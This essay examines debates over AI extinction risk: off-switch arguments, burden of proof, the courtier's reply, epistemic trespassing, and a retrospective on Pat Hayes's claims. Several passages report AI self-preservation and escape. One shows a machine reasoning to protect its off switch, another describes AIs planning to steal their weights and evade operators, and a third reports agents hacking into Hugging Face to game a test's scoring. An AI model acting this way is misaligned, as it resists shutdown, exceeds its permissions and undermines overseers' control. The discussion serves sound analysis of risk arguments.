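Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a short reply to the objection that we could just switch the machine off. A robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to protect its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. To follow this, a reader has to accept that a machine can pursue a goal, work out that being off would prevent it from succeeding, and do something about it. Only the last step requires the machine to be very powerful.

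Russell also suggests keeping the switch working by making the machine uncertain about what its user wants. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the user, and the user knows which. Going ahead is worth +2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the user switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average is half of +10, or +5. A machine designed to serve the user's interests therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. It loses this incentive if it becomes certain about the plan's value, or if the user is a poor enough judge. Russell therefore partly agrees with the sceptic that people could switch off a machine, provided somebody had designed it to let them.

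Bengio's FAQ takes only a few lines to answer the objection that we could just switch an AI off. He says an AI might resist because it had come to want to preserve itself, but he explains that possibility two questions earlier, so a reader who skips to the off-switch question will miss it. He also gives two reasons that a reader can accept without any theory of what an AI wants. Software is easy to copy, and people who rely on a system may fight to keep it running.

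A year later, Bengio shortened the other argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. An AI that wanted to preserve itself would resist being turned off, and might try to control people or get rid of them to make sure. The simplest reason it might want this, he says, is that somebody gave it that goal, perhaps one of the few people who would welcome AI overlords. He also mentions instrumental convergence, but his argument no longer depends on it. The reader only has to accept that such a person would get hold of a powerful enough system. The drawback is that a sceptic can now say that the problem is a few dangerous people, and that governments should stop them.

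Yudkowsky and Soares's online answer, *Can we just pull the plug?*, begins with facts about business. The most powerful AIs run in company datacentres, so turning off a phone doesn't affect them, and companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. The reader needs to assume almost nothing about the nature of intelligence to accept these points. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a smarter-than-human AI would bide its time, hide its plans and escape before anyone noticed, perhaps to a rogue state's datacentre or to stolen computers that could run a smaller copy. To accept this, the reader has to assume much more, namely that the AI has aims that escape would serve, understands its own situation, can deceive its operators, can get past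 their security and can find somewhere else to run.

If readers have an 80% chance of accepting each step, as assumed earlier, about half would accept all three of Russell's steps and about a third would accept all five of these. The point about revenue would persuade many more, but it shows only that companies would be reluctant to use the switch, not that the switch wouldn't work.

Swoboda and colleagues give a similar account of escape, involving backup copies, hacking and threats, and they openly state the assumption behind it. They define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. If a reader accepts that such a machine is possible, it follows almost automatically that it would have thought about the off switch. A sceptic who doubts that possibility, as Pat Hayes did, has no reason to be persuaded.

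They find Pinker's version more promising, because people still have control before anyone builds the AI. But they reply that developers would have to recognise the danger in time and all hold back, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Bengio adds that people sometimes go ahead even when they see a danger. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

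Sceptics who say that people can switch AI off are closer to those who worry about it than they sound. Malo Bourgon of MIRI argued for building an off switch when he gave evidence to Canadian members of parliament, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal means to stop pushing AI further if governments decided to. He says that people can't yet switch AI off and should make sure that they can.

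### A critic who had read the book

A reply to someone who already knows the case can skip nearly all of these steps. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and rejected its near-certainty. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it had failed. There was a 10% chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that researchers find better methods in time, 60% that a near miss frightens people into shutting it down, and 20% that it proves unable to defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is

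0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

He thought that even this was an insane risk to run, and encouraged his readers to look for jobs in AI safety.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered him in 2026 in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms restated the five stages in his own words and had Bentham's Bulldog confirm that the paraphrase was accurate. When Harms asked what sort of near miss would be enough, Bentham's Bulldog said it might be the first time an AI committed a murder. Bentham's Bulldog also backed away somewhat from his claim that existing models were "nice and friendly", saying it was more that they weren't agentic, meaning that they did little to pursue goals of their own.

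The stage in which people shut the AI down is a better version of Schmidt's objection, since it concerns an AI that is dangerous but not yet unstoppable. Harms replied that the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and then keep up a more or less permanent ban. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. But lowering the estimate for this stage from 60% to one in three raises the overall risk only from 2.6% to about 4%. The two stages about making AI safe matter far more. If each had a 30% chance of success instead of 70%, and the shutdown estimate stayed at 60%, the overall risk would be about 14%.

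On those stages the two men made little progress. Harms had concentrated on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He argued that it rewards telling people what they want to hear, so an AI that slaveholders trained this way would have learned to argue for slavery. A commenter called 1a3orn suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had been using "RLHF" as shorthand for all the ordinary methods of making models behave. Harms confirmed this with Bentham's Bulldog and added a correction to the essay. Both men had approved the paraphrase containing "RLHF", but they had meant different things by the term.

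The exchange shows what careful replies can achieve. The critic conceded a point, Harms corrected a mistake, and readers can see that the main disagreement is about how well training works. It also required a very long essay, whose length Harms apologises for at the end, and a critic who had read the book and was willing to answer questions about what he meant.

### What easy refutations do to the people who write them

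The main argument against answering common objections is that they are often weak, and refuting them can make people overconfident. In *The Cowpox of Doubt*, Scott Alexander (2014) complains about people who endlessly debunk homeopathy, creationism and moon-landing hoax theories for fun. Most of them have never been tempted to believe any of it, and he says the repeated debunking leads them to think that all false beliefs are obvious and that they are immune to them.

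Debunkers also get away with sloppy arguments. People will say that no study has ever found homeopathy effective, when dozens have, including large double-blind trials. Alexander doesn't think homeopathy works, but he thinks the reasons for distrusting those studies are subtler than most debunkers realise. He also thinks that people who face no consequences for a bad argument about homeopathy will use the same kind of argument on a question where they might be wrong.

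The cowpox of his title is a mild infection that protects against smallpox. A Christian who is told that Jesus is just a copy of the god Mithras can look it up, find that it is untrue, and take the next argument for atheism less seriously, however good it is. In the same way, someone who has seen a dozen refutations of "just unplug it" may assume that the holes on Grace's list are just as easy to refute.

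Psychologists who study this effect think it needs two ingredients, which Compton (2018) describes in *Inoculation and/as doubt* as a threat and a refutation. The threat makes people feel that their belief is vulnerable and motivates them to defend it, and the refutation gives them the means to do so. The Mithras story has both. The homeopathy debunkers never felt threatened, so their trouble looks more like complacency than inoculation. Proponents of AI risk could suffer from either, depending on whether the objection ever worried them.

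Alexander mostly objects to refuting beliefs that nobody in the audience holds, but plenty of people do believe that someone could just switch off a dangerous AI. An answer written for them corrects a real mistake. The same answer is much more likely to do the harm he describes when it is passed around among people who have never doubted the risk. One of his commenters, blacktrance, suggested a better use for other people's errors, which is to ask how we would find out if we were making similar mistakes that looked just as dumb to someone who knew more.

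It also helps to answer the best version of an objection. Swoboda and colleagues do this by writing out the premises and saying which checkpoints they find promising. A good written answer can leave more time for strong objections, because nobody has to write it twice. That only works if the writers spend the time on people like Grace and correctly judge which objections are weak. The people at MIRI's strategy meeting had trouble judging that from second-hand quotations.

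## The case that those who raise the alarm carry the burden

When Kruel emailed academics, some told him to come back once he knew enough about AI, which is how people worried about AI often treat sceptics. Kruel later quoted some of the replies. One researcher described the worries as "highly specific, conjunctive, non-evidence-backed speculations on possible bad outcomes". Another thought the worriers had "sprinkled enough mathematics and logic over their fantasies" to look respectable. Someone else called them bright, starry-eyed adults who had never quite outgrown a teenage addiction to science fiction. Kruel admitted that these critics knew a lot more than he did.

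Bengio says that estimating the risk takes background in several fields besides AI, which probably means that nearly everybody in the dispute lacks some of it. Each side can therefore tell the other to go and read more. Sceptics hold that the work falls to whoever makes an extraordinary claim. That person has to make the claim intelligible and give reasons for it, and nobody else has to disprove it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's example was a teapot, too small for any telescope to see, in orbit between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could prove that it wasn't there, but he could hardly expect people to believe in it for that reason.

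Another argument for the principle is that it saves time. Suppose ten groups a year each tell a professor that the world is in danger and that understanding why takes 50 hours of reading. Checking all ten claims would take the professor 500 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. Each group has already done its own reading and could write one summary for everyone, so it would take much less time for the groups to explain.

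### The courtier's reply

Sceptics of religion use the term "courtier's reply" for answering a criticism by saying that the critic hasn't read enough, without showing how the unread work answers it. The term comes from the biologist PZ Myers, who in 2006 was defending Richard Dawkins after his book *The God Delusion* annoyed reviewers by ignoring serious theology. Myers imagined a courtier defending the naked emperor in Hans Christian Andersen's story. The courtier complains that Dawkins has not read Count Roderigo of Seville on the leather of the emperor's boots, or Bellini on the luminescence of his feathered hat.

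The charge holds when the critic is attacking a premise that the unread work takes for granted, as treatises on the emperor's boots assume that he is wearing boots. The charge fails when the unread work contains the reasons or evidence for the premise, or shows that the critic has attacked something nobody claims. *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a post on the blog Dangerous Idea, similarly argues that anyone can discover that the emperor is naked by looking, but whether Dawkins can ignore the details of theism depends on which of them bear on his reasons for rejecting it. Often the dispute is about which details matter in this way. In *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013), an atheist blogger writes that typically a writer argues against a particular conception of God, and a critic answers that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated one.

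Whether a critic needs background knowledge can depend on the question. The biologist Jerry Coyne argued in a book that science and religion are incompatible. Timothy Beal, a biblical scholar, complained that Coyne had ignored academic biblical studies, which show that the Bible is the work of thousands of hands over thousands of years. The biochemist Larry Moran replied in *The Courtiers start replying* (2015) that this was like debating whether Bilbo Baggins wrote *The Hobbit*. Moran is right if the question is whether any god exists, because the number of people who wrote the Bible hardly bears on that. But if the question is whether religious people have to treat the Bible as a book without errors, Beal's scholarship is evidence and Coyne would need to know about it.

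Moran makes the same demand in his own field. As one of his readers pointed out, he keeps telling creationists that they are attacking a version of evolutionary theory that has never existed. A creationist who called this a courtier's reply would be wrong, because the textbooks that creationists haven't read present evidence from fossils and genetics.

Pat Hayes's answers to Kruel show that referring a sceptic to the AI-risk literature can be fair or unfair, depending on the objection. Hayes objected to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Sending him to MIRI's papers on the Löbian obstacle would have been a courtier's reply, because those papers don't argue that superhuman machines are possible. But he also took comfort from machines' lack of feelings about people. The literature on instrumental convergence addresses this directly, so he could not fairly call it irrelevant, though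 he could reject its reasoning.

A critic can't tell which kind of reading it is before doing it, but the person who recommends it can. Another of Moran's readers asked why, if scholars had already refuted Coyne, Beal did not give the refutation. In *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr*, Dennett (2007) had asked much the same of Orr, who had said in a review that Dawkins failed to come to grips with religious thought. Dennett had looked through large piles of it himself and wanted to know which thinkers Orr meant. By the end of the exchange he had asked twice.

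By this standard, Muehlhauser should have quoted Bostrom to Pei Wang straight away, since the passage contained the disputed premise.

### Arguments that a reader cannot judge

A critic may also refuse to read a long argument because they don't trust themselves to judge it. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander came to think that lacking this skill might be a good thing, because reading Velikovsky and the rebuttals had shown him that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history.

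He escaped by reading other crackpots. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these theories had to be false, he now knew that false arguments about ancient history regularly convinced him. In the 2019 version of the essay he calls it "the correct Bayesian action" to ignore such arguments and keep his prior. The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, where the odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false:

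new odds = old odds × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

Suppose a reader gives a theory a 1% chance of being true. If true and false theories of this type each convince the reader 90% of the time, being convinced is no evidence for the theory, and the chance stays at 1%. If the reader has a little skill, so that false theories convince them only 45% of the time, being convinced raises the chance to about 2%. Ignoring an argument completely is therefore right only for someone with no skill at all in the field. Alexander says he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and distrusts it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

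A layperson who applies this to AI risk should ignore the long arguments of both Yudkowsky and the sceptics. They would then have to accept what the professors say, as Alexander did with ancient history. But professors of AI do not agree about extinction the way professors of archaeology agree about Velikovsky. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar. Leaving aside who chooses to answer such surveys, a layperson who defers to the field would not put the risk at zero, and would find it hard to call the claim extraordinary.

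An AI researcher is in a different position, because someone who has spent forty years on AI can hardly claim to be unable to judge what machines might do. They could reasonably say that questions about a machine's goals and the future of civilisation lie outside their subject. But that would only justify saying they can't judge the argument, not calling the idea ludicrous, as Hayes had.

Alexander also sees a drawback to this kind of caution. He says that only people who never learn it can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, and make it well enough known that others start to consider it. He thinks these same people are more likely to become terrorists or fall for pseudohistory, since anyone with a clever argument can talk them into anything.

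### Cegłowski's talk

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk to a conference in Zagreb. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still describing the talk to new readers nearly ten years later.

Cegłowski had read Bostrom's book, so nobody could answer him by telling him to read it. He lays out its argument in six premises: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far smarter than ours are possible, computers can still get much faster, a machine mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. He finds the early ones easy to accept, and most of his objections are about intelligence and motivation. He says nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximised, and the human level may be a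 trade-off. Nor does intelligence guarantee control over others, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Complex minds probably have complex motives, he argues, so a paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He also doubts that a smart mind must want to improve itself, because the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

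The objection about definitions is the best of these and is close to Hayes's. The cat example is less convincing, because people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, even though nobody can reason with a cat. The roommate example shows that a very intelligent being need not be ambitious. A proponent can accept this and still worry, since one ambitious system would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

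Cegłowski calls all of this the inside view, judging an argument on its merits. He also recommends an outside view. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems irrefutable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. He finds similar warning signs in AI risk: a god that people build for themselves, several routes to immortality, an urgent deadline and a need for money. He says its followers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and conclude that nothing else is worth working on.

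He also compares AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Believers in AI risk, he says, build "crystal palaces of thought", climb inside and pull the ladder up behind them. This is roughly how an argument looks to someone a long inferential distance away from it. The remark about experiments, however, is now badly out of date. Researchers can put an AI in a situation where deceiving its operators would serve its goal and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs planning to steal their own weights, and that sort of evidence hardly existed in 2016.

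On LessWrong, one commenter defended the talk as a case for a very strong prior against the ideas in Bostrom's book. Another was willing to start with a low prior but replied that the conclusion depended on the strength of the evidence, and that there was plenty. Bayes' rule shows how enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Suppose someone gives the risk a chance of one in a thousand and then meets ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which brings the chance to about 50%. But if the ten pieces are ten essays repeating one argument, they count as a single piece, and the chance rises only to about 0.2%. Someone who has read a lot by a small group of like-minded people may have much less evidence than they think.

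The same commenter said it was by then obvious that all the important people took AI alignment seriously. That was also outside-view evidence, and Cegłowski had already mentioned that Hawking, Elon Musk and many investors found the argument persuasive. The commenter made a better point about the talk's opening, in which physicists in 1945 ask whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, a concern Cegłowski calls legitimate. The commenter pointed out that the physicists did the calculation instead of mocking the idea, because all life was at stake. To an outsider, a secretive group in the desert discussing whether the atmosphere might burn would have looked rather like the visitors in robes.

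Cegłowski says the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has laws like that for minds, which he thinks are as mysterious to us as chemistry was to the alchemists. This lack of understanding is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and of safety.

The commenter also asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a response. Eleven weeks later, MIRI published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), which goes through the talk point by point. It covers the talk's wider implications, then the inside-view arguments, and finally how people conduct such discussions.

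### Sceptics who stay out of the debate

Some well-known sceptics are contemptuous of the debate. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." But he had argued his case in public the year before, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

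Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), prefer ridicule. The University of Washington's announcement of one of their lectures, *The AI Con with Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna* (2025), lists four questions, starting with whether AI is on the brink of world domination, and gives the answers as "no, they wish, LOL, and definitely not". On their podcast, Bender (2024) promised listeners "some doomers to deflate" and said that the show finds the worst hype and pops it with "the sharpest needles we can find". In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they and a guest went through a video of a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Tegmark, and described it as the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

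They clearly do read and watch what the other side produces, including the footnotes, but they refuse to treat it as a serious position. One reason is tactical. They think ridicule helps keep big technology companies' claims in check, as they explained in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis*. They also dispute the premises. In a 2025 interview with the radio station KQED, they said that people who promote AI and people who fear it are flip sides of the same coin, and that the term "AI" is itself misleading. Someone who thinks both groups share a false belief about how powerful the technology will become has no need to study a paper on how to control a superintelligence. But tests of the newest systems are evidence about that belief, so a sceptic has to keep up with them, whatever they think of the theory.

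Bender has also called talk of doom a huge distraction from real harms, including discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. This claim about priorities depends on how likely extinction is, a question she declines to debate. Governments would be right to spend time on a 5% chance of extinction, but they would be wasting that time if the chance were practically zero.

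Other sceptics focus on motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected AI leaders who warn of one of having ulterior reasons. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. C. S. Lewis called it Bulverism to assume that someone is wrong and go straight on to explain why they believe it. Motives do matter to a listener who can't judge the arguments and has to decide whom to trust. But judging speakers by their motives would discount Huang too, since Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on. This approach is also harder to apply to Hinton, who, SiliconANGLE (2023) reports, answered such suspicions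 by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

### A sceptic who asked

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught AI to a very large audience, did what proponents say they want sceptics to do. In the spring of 2023, Bengio, Hinton and many others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, that he didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. Because he respected some of the signatories, he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to talk to people who had thought about the risk and report back, and he asked readers to suggest names.

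A LessWrong commenter thought plenty of people could explain AI risk to one sceptic, but that it would be a mess if they all tried, and suggested Bengio among others. The commenter also sketched an explanation in stages. It would start with someone telling an AI to destroy humanity, then move to someone telling an AI to help humanity and getting something terrible by mistake. The last stage would explain why an AI with a harmless-sounding task might seek power, though the commenter thought most people would not need it.

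That Halloween, Ng reported back in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he had talked to worried that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI would wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He added that some people who spread the fear had money to gain from it, and that the fear was putting school students off careers in AI.

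This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' side, because Ng sought out the argument and didn't find a version he thought he could assess. The two worries he mentions roughly match the first two stages of the commenter's plan. He doesn't mention instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting danger from an AI that nobody meant to be harmful. Perhaps nobody told him about it, or perhaps he heard it and thought it as vague as the rest. Either way, he was willing to listen, and the people who explained the risk to him still failed to get the central argument into his account.

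His complaint about proving a negative is fair, but nobody needed him to prove one. The burden of proof determines only who has to give reasons first, so it leaves open what to do while those reasons are incomplete. Even a small probability can justify precautions, as Bentham's Bulldog thought his 2.6% did. Huang's 0% is a very strong claim, and anyone who makes it needs reasons as much as someone who predicts disaster.

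We should perhaps also expect the risks that people still worry about to be vague. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel imagines several possible dangers, each with about a 10% chance of leading to an existential disaster by default. If researchers come to understand one clearly, there is a 90% chance that they will worry about it less. Suppose there are ten such dangers, and only five are easy to analyse. On average, four or five of those will come to look less worrying, while the five that nobody can analyse stay at 10%. Most of the remaining worries will then be vague, even if nobody has been dishonest or foolish. Ng is entitled to find this frustrating, but in Garfinkel's example the right estimate for each vague danger is still 10%. The alien signals would belong on the list only if they had started with a similar chance of leading to disaster.

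Ng has since come to disagree more with the people he consulted. In a later letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he discussed why people who know a lot about AI take positions he considers extreme and based less on science than on science fiction. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September 2026 Ng also described the warnings as a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation.

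The same month, another prominent sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responded to a warning more carefully. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects the prediction, but first defends Coxon against people spreading lies about his career. It then separates what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what people inside the two companies think, from what was speculation or outside his expertise. Coxon had at least given a date, which made his claim easier to answer than "it could happen".

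## Whether objections from outsiders carry information

When a sceptic hasn't read the case for AI risk, proponents can easily explain the objection by assuming the sceptic would drop it after reading. One LessWrong commenter told Kruel this openly. The commenter had believed more or less what Kruel believed until reading the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collection of several hundred essays on reasoning, changed their mind. If Kruel had read the Sequences and still disagreed, the commenter said, he might have found a flaw worth investigating. But Kruel had read only about thirty of the essays, so the commenter thought the simplest explanation was that he was wrong for the same reasons the commenter had been.

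Bayes' rule applies to dismissals of AI risk as it did to Velikovsky's theories. If researchers who don't know the arguments are equally likely to dismiss the risk whether or not it is real, their dismissals are not evidence, however distinguished they are. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that researchers who do know the arguments dismiss the risk 60% of the time if it is not real and 30% of the time if it is. One dismissal from this group halves the odds, so someone who had put the risk at 10% should lower it to about 5%, whereas a dismissal from the first group should leave it at 10%.

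### A test of Hayes's background

A commenter in the thread about Pat Hayes's interview proposed that Kruel ask experts directly whether they had heard of certain formal theories of ideal AI, guessing that their opinions about self-improving AI might depend on it. These theories included AIXI, Solomonoff induction (a mathematical recipe for prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could express) and Gödel machines (programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the change is an improvement). An expert who didn't know of these ideas might think for that reason alone that nobody had any approach to self-improving AI.

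It was a good test, because the commenter had said in advance what ignorance would explain, and Hayes could have failed it. He passed, replying that he was familiar with Solomonoff induction, with the work of AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, and with the field generally. He regarded it as background theory with no direct bearing on AI practice and didn't expect it to produce a leap in general AI. He added that general AI, as a separate field, had achieved nothing so far, and he suspected it existed only because most experts in actual AI did not find "hysterical dystopian AI futurism" plausible.

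So the explanation from ignorance failed on the only point anyone checked, though it might still hold on others. The question was about designs for ideal machines, and someone can know all those designs without having thought about why a machine with a harmless goal might try to acquire more resources. The commenter had listed other possible gaps of this kind, including careless thinking about what a goal implies, but struggled to think of uncontroversial questions that would reveal them.

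Knowing the theory didn't seem to push people towards one view of the risk either. Hayes and Shane Legg both knew it, but Hayes put the risk at zero, while Legg ranked AI as the greatest existential risk. Another commenter was less afraid of Kruel's interviewees than of Legg, who did first-rate technical work and welcomed progress on a practical version of AIXI despite his view of the risk.

People in the thread also disagreed briefly about whether the experts' dismissal was good news. One person said their confidence was great news and that everyone should now expect humanity to survive. A second took it as bad news, since people who deny a danger are less likely to prevent it. A third objected that nobody can consistently be depressed both by "we're all going to die" and by "everything will be fine". The second person replied that they had only called the latter bad news, and that hearing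 researchers acknowledge more risk would be encouraging. This is consistent for someone who thinks the experts know little about whether the danger is real but have a lot of influence over whether anybody deals with it.

### Hayes's claims in late 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of Hayes's claims about what machines could and would do. He was largely right that the formal theories would not matter much in practice. Companies built today's most capable systems by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, not by writing Gödel machines. He also predicted that a self-driving car would be a far better driver than any human. "Any human" may still be too strong, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than humans.

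His complaint about placing intelligence on a single scale has also held up well. He said machines were superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones, which is roughly what he described.

He did worse on learning. He thought a machine that learns gets "more informed, but not more intelligent". In one sense he was right that the learning engine doesn't change, because a modern AI model's training procedure stays the same throughout. But the model starts as random numbers and ends up able to write software and prove theorems that appear nowhere in its training data, and most people would call that becoming more intelligent. He also said that progress in AI was slow but steady, and it has not been slow.

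Hayes said that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification "in any useful sense". He therefore gave zero probability to a human-level AI making itself massively superhuman over any period from hours to five years. The premise was reasonable at the time and is much weaker now, because AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has made rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. But when they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The agents dated from mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with better ones. Nobody has seen an AI go from human to vastly superhuman ability within hours, and whether it could happen over a few years is still open. Hayes needed much better support than the lack of a demonstration to justify a probability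 of zero.

Hayes was most confident in his claims about danger. He saw no "inherent, even slight, danger" in a superintelligent machine that answers questions, because it would have no ambition and no means of changing anything. Even Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies and thinks science-fiction scenarios of AI catastrophe are mostly a vessel for fear, accepts in *Big AI to humanity* that AIs hacking out of their containers is "already happening". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded the following month that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given the agents a lust for power, but they had a task, and breaking into somebody else's computers looked like a way to do better at it. The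 commenters had said something close to this about Hayes's unworldly boffin.

In fairness to Hayes, he was describing a machine that only answers questions, whereas these agents could run commands. He also accepted that there could be trouble if people set out to build a machine with ambitions, which as far as he knew nobody was doing. Companies now deliberately build systems that pursue goals over long tasks, so his reassurance applies to fewer of today's machines.

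Neither the break-in nor humanity's survival so far settles whether AI could cause human extinction, so neither refutes Hayes's estimate of zero or Tim Finin's of one in a thousand. But Hayes's arguments about learning and about machines without ambitions no longer support his estimate. A proponent who ignored him for lack of background would have been wrong about his background and missed his correct objection to the formal theories, but deferring to him because he knew the field would have misled them about danger.

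### Trespassing in both directions

An outsider's objection may be a case of epistemic trespassing, a philosopher's term for passing judgement with an expert's confidence in a field where one is not an expert. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) starts with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their looking into those questions.

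Trespassing is easy to do by accident because many questions belong to more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, and one of his examples is what killed off the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. Whether AI could cause human extinction is surely another. The answer depends on how training works, what a system with goals would do, how secure computers are, and how companies and governments react to warnings, so almost everyone who answers confidently is trespassing in at least one field.

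The charge of lacking the background is usually made against AI engineers who call the risk zero, but it applies just as well to risk theorists who make confident claims about engineering. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, complains that many of the arguments he first absorbed relied on a picture of future AI as something like AIXI, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. Neither looks much like the neural networks people later built. He says that worries about alien values, a desire for world domination and self-improvement may not apply by default to systems in the near future. He isn't sure which of the old worries carry over, and a theorist who has never trained a model is badly placed to tell him.

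Ballantyne thinks that honest trespassers usually have two options. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. Or they can make narrower claims, including conditional ones. For example, a risk theorist could say that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal would resist being switched off, and leave engineers to judge whether training produces fixed goals. Some of Kruel's correspondents took the second, more modest option, including one who declined to answer, saying they were a roboticist and not a futurist.

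Trespassers can also defend themselves by arguing that the other field has no evidence that bears on their view. Hayes did this when he called the formal theories irrelevant to practice. Ballantyne thinks this defence works against astrology, but he warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than being right about it. Many philosophers have told him that the Gettier problem, a puzzle about how to define knowledge, was a complete waste of time. Hayes was entitled to use the defence against Solomonoff induction because he had studied it. Whether he was entitled to use it against the arguments about machines' goals depends on whether he had read them, and Kruel never asked him that.

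Another defence is that skills carry over between fields. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light, and when the researchers changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. The explanation helped because the same principle applied at both depths. An engineer's knowledge of how training goes wrong probably applies to whether a future AI system will pick up goals nobody intended, but it is much less obvious that it applies to how governments would behave in an emergency. Ballantyne expects that attempts to transfer skills between fields will often fail, and that the people who fail will think they have succeeded.

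Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the skills and evidence they need more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a trespasser also needs a good sense of whom to defer to. By deferring, Levy and Varley mean taking other people's opinions, and the shape of the debate, very seriously. Saying "the whole idea is ludicrous" doesn't meet that standard, and neither does refusing to hear an engineer's objection until the engineer has read several hundred essays.

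Who counts as an outsider also depends on where one field ends and another begins. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blogger answered Ballantyne by questioning who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. In the Hayes thread, a commenter discounted Hayes because ordinary AI and general AI were "two different fields, the names of which are misleadingly similar". Hayes answered that the second field hardly existed. The most general systems later came out of mainstream machine learning, so the boundary that made Hayes an outsider was in the wrong place.

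### Field's survey

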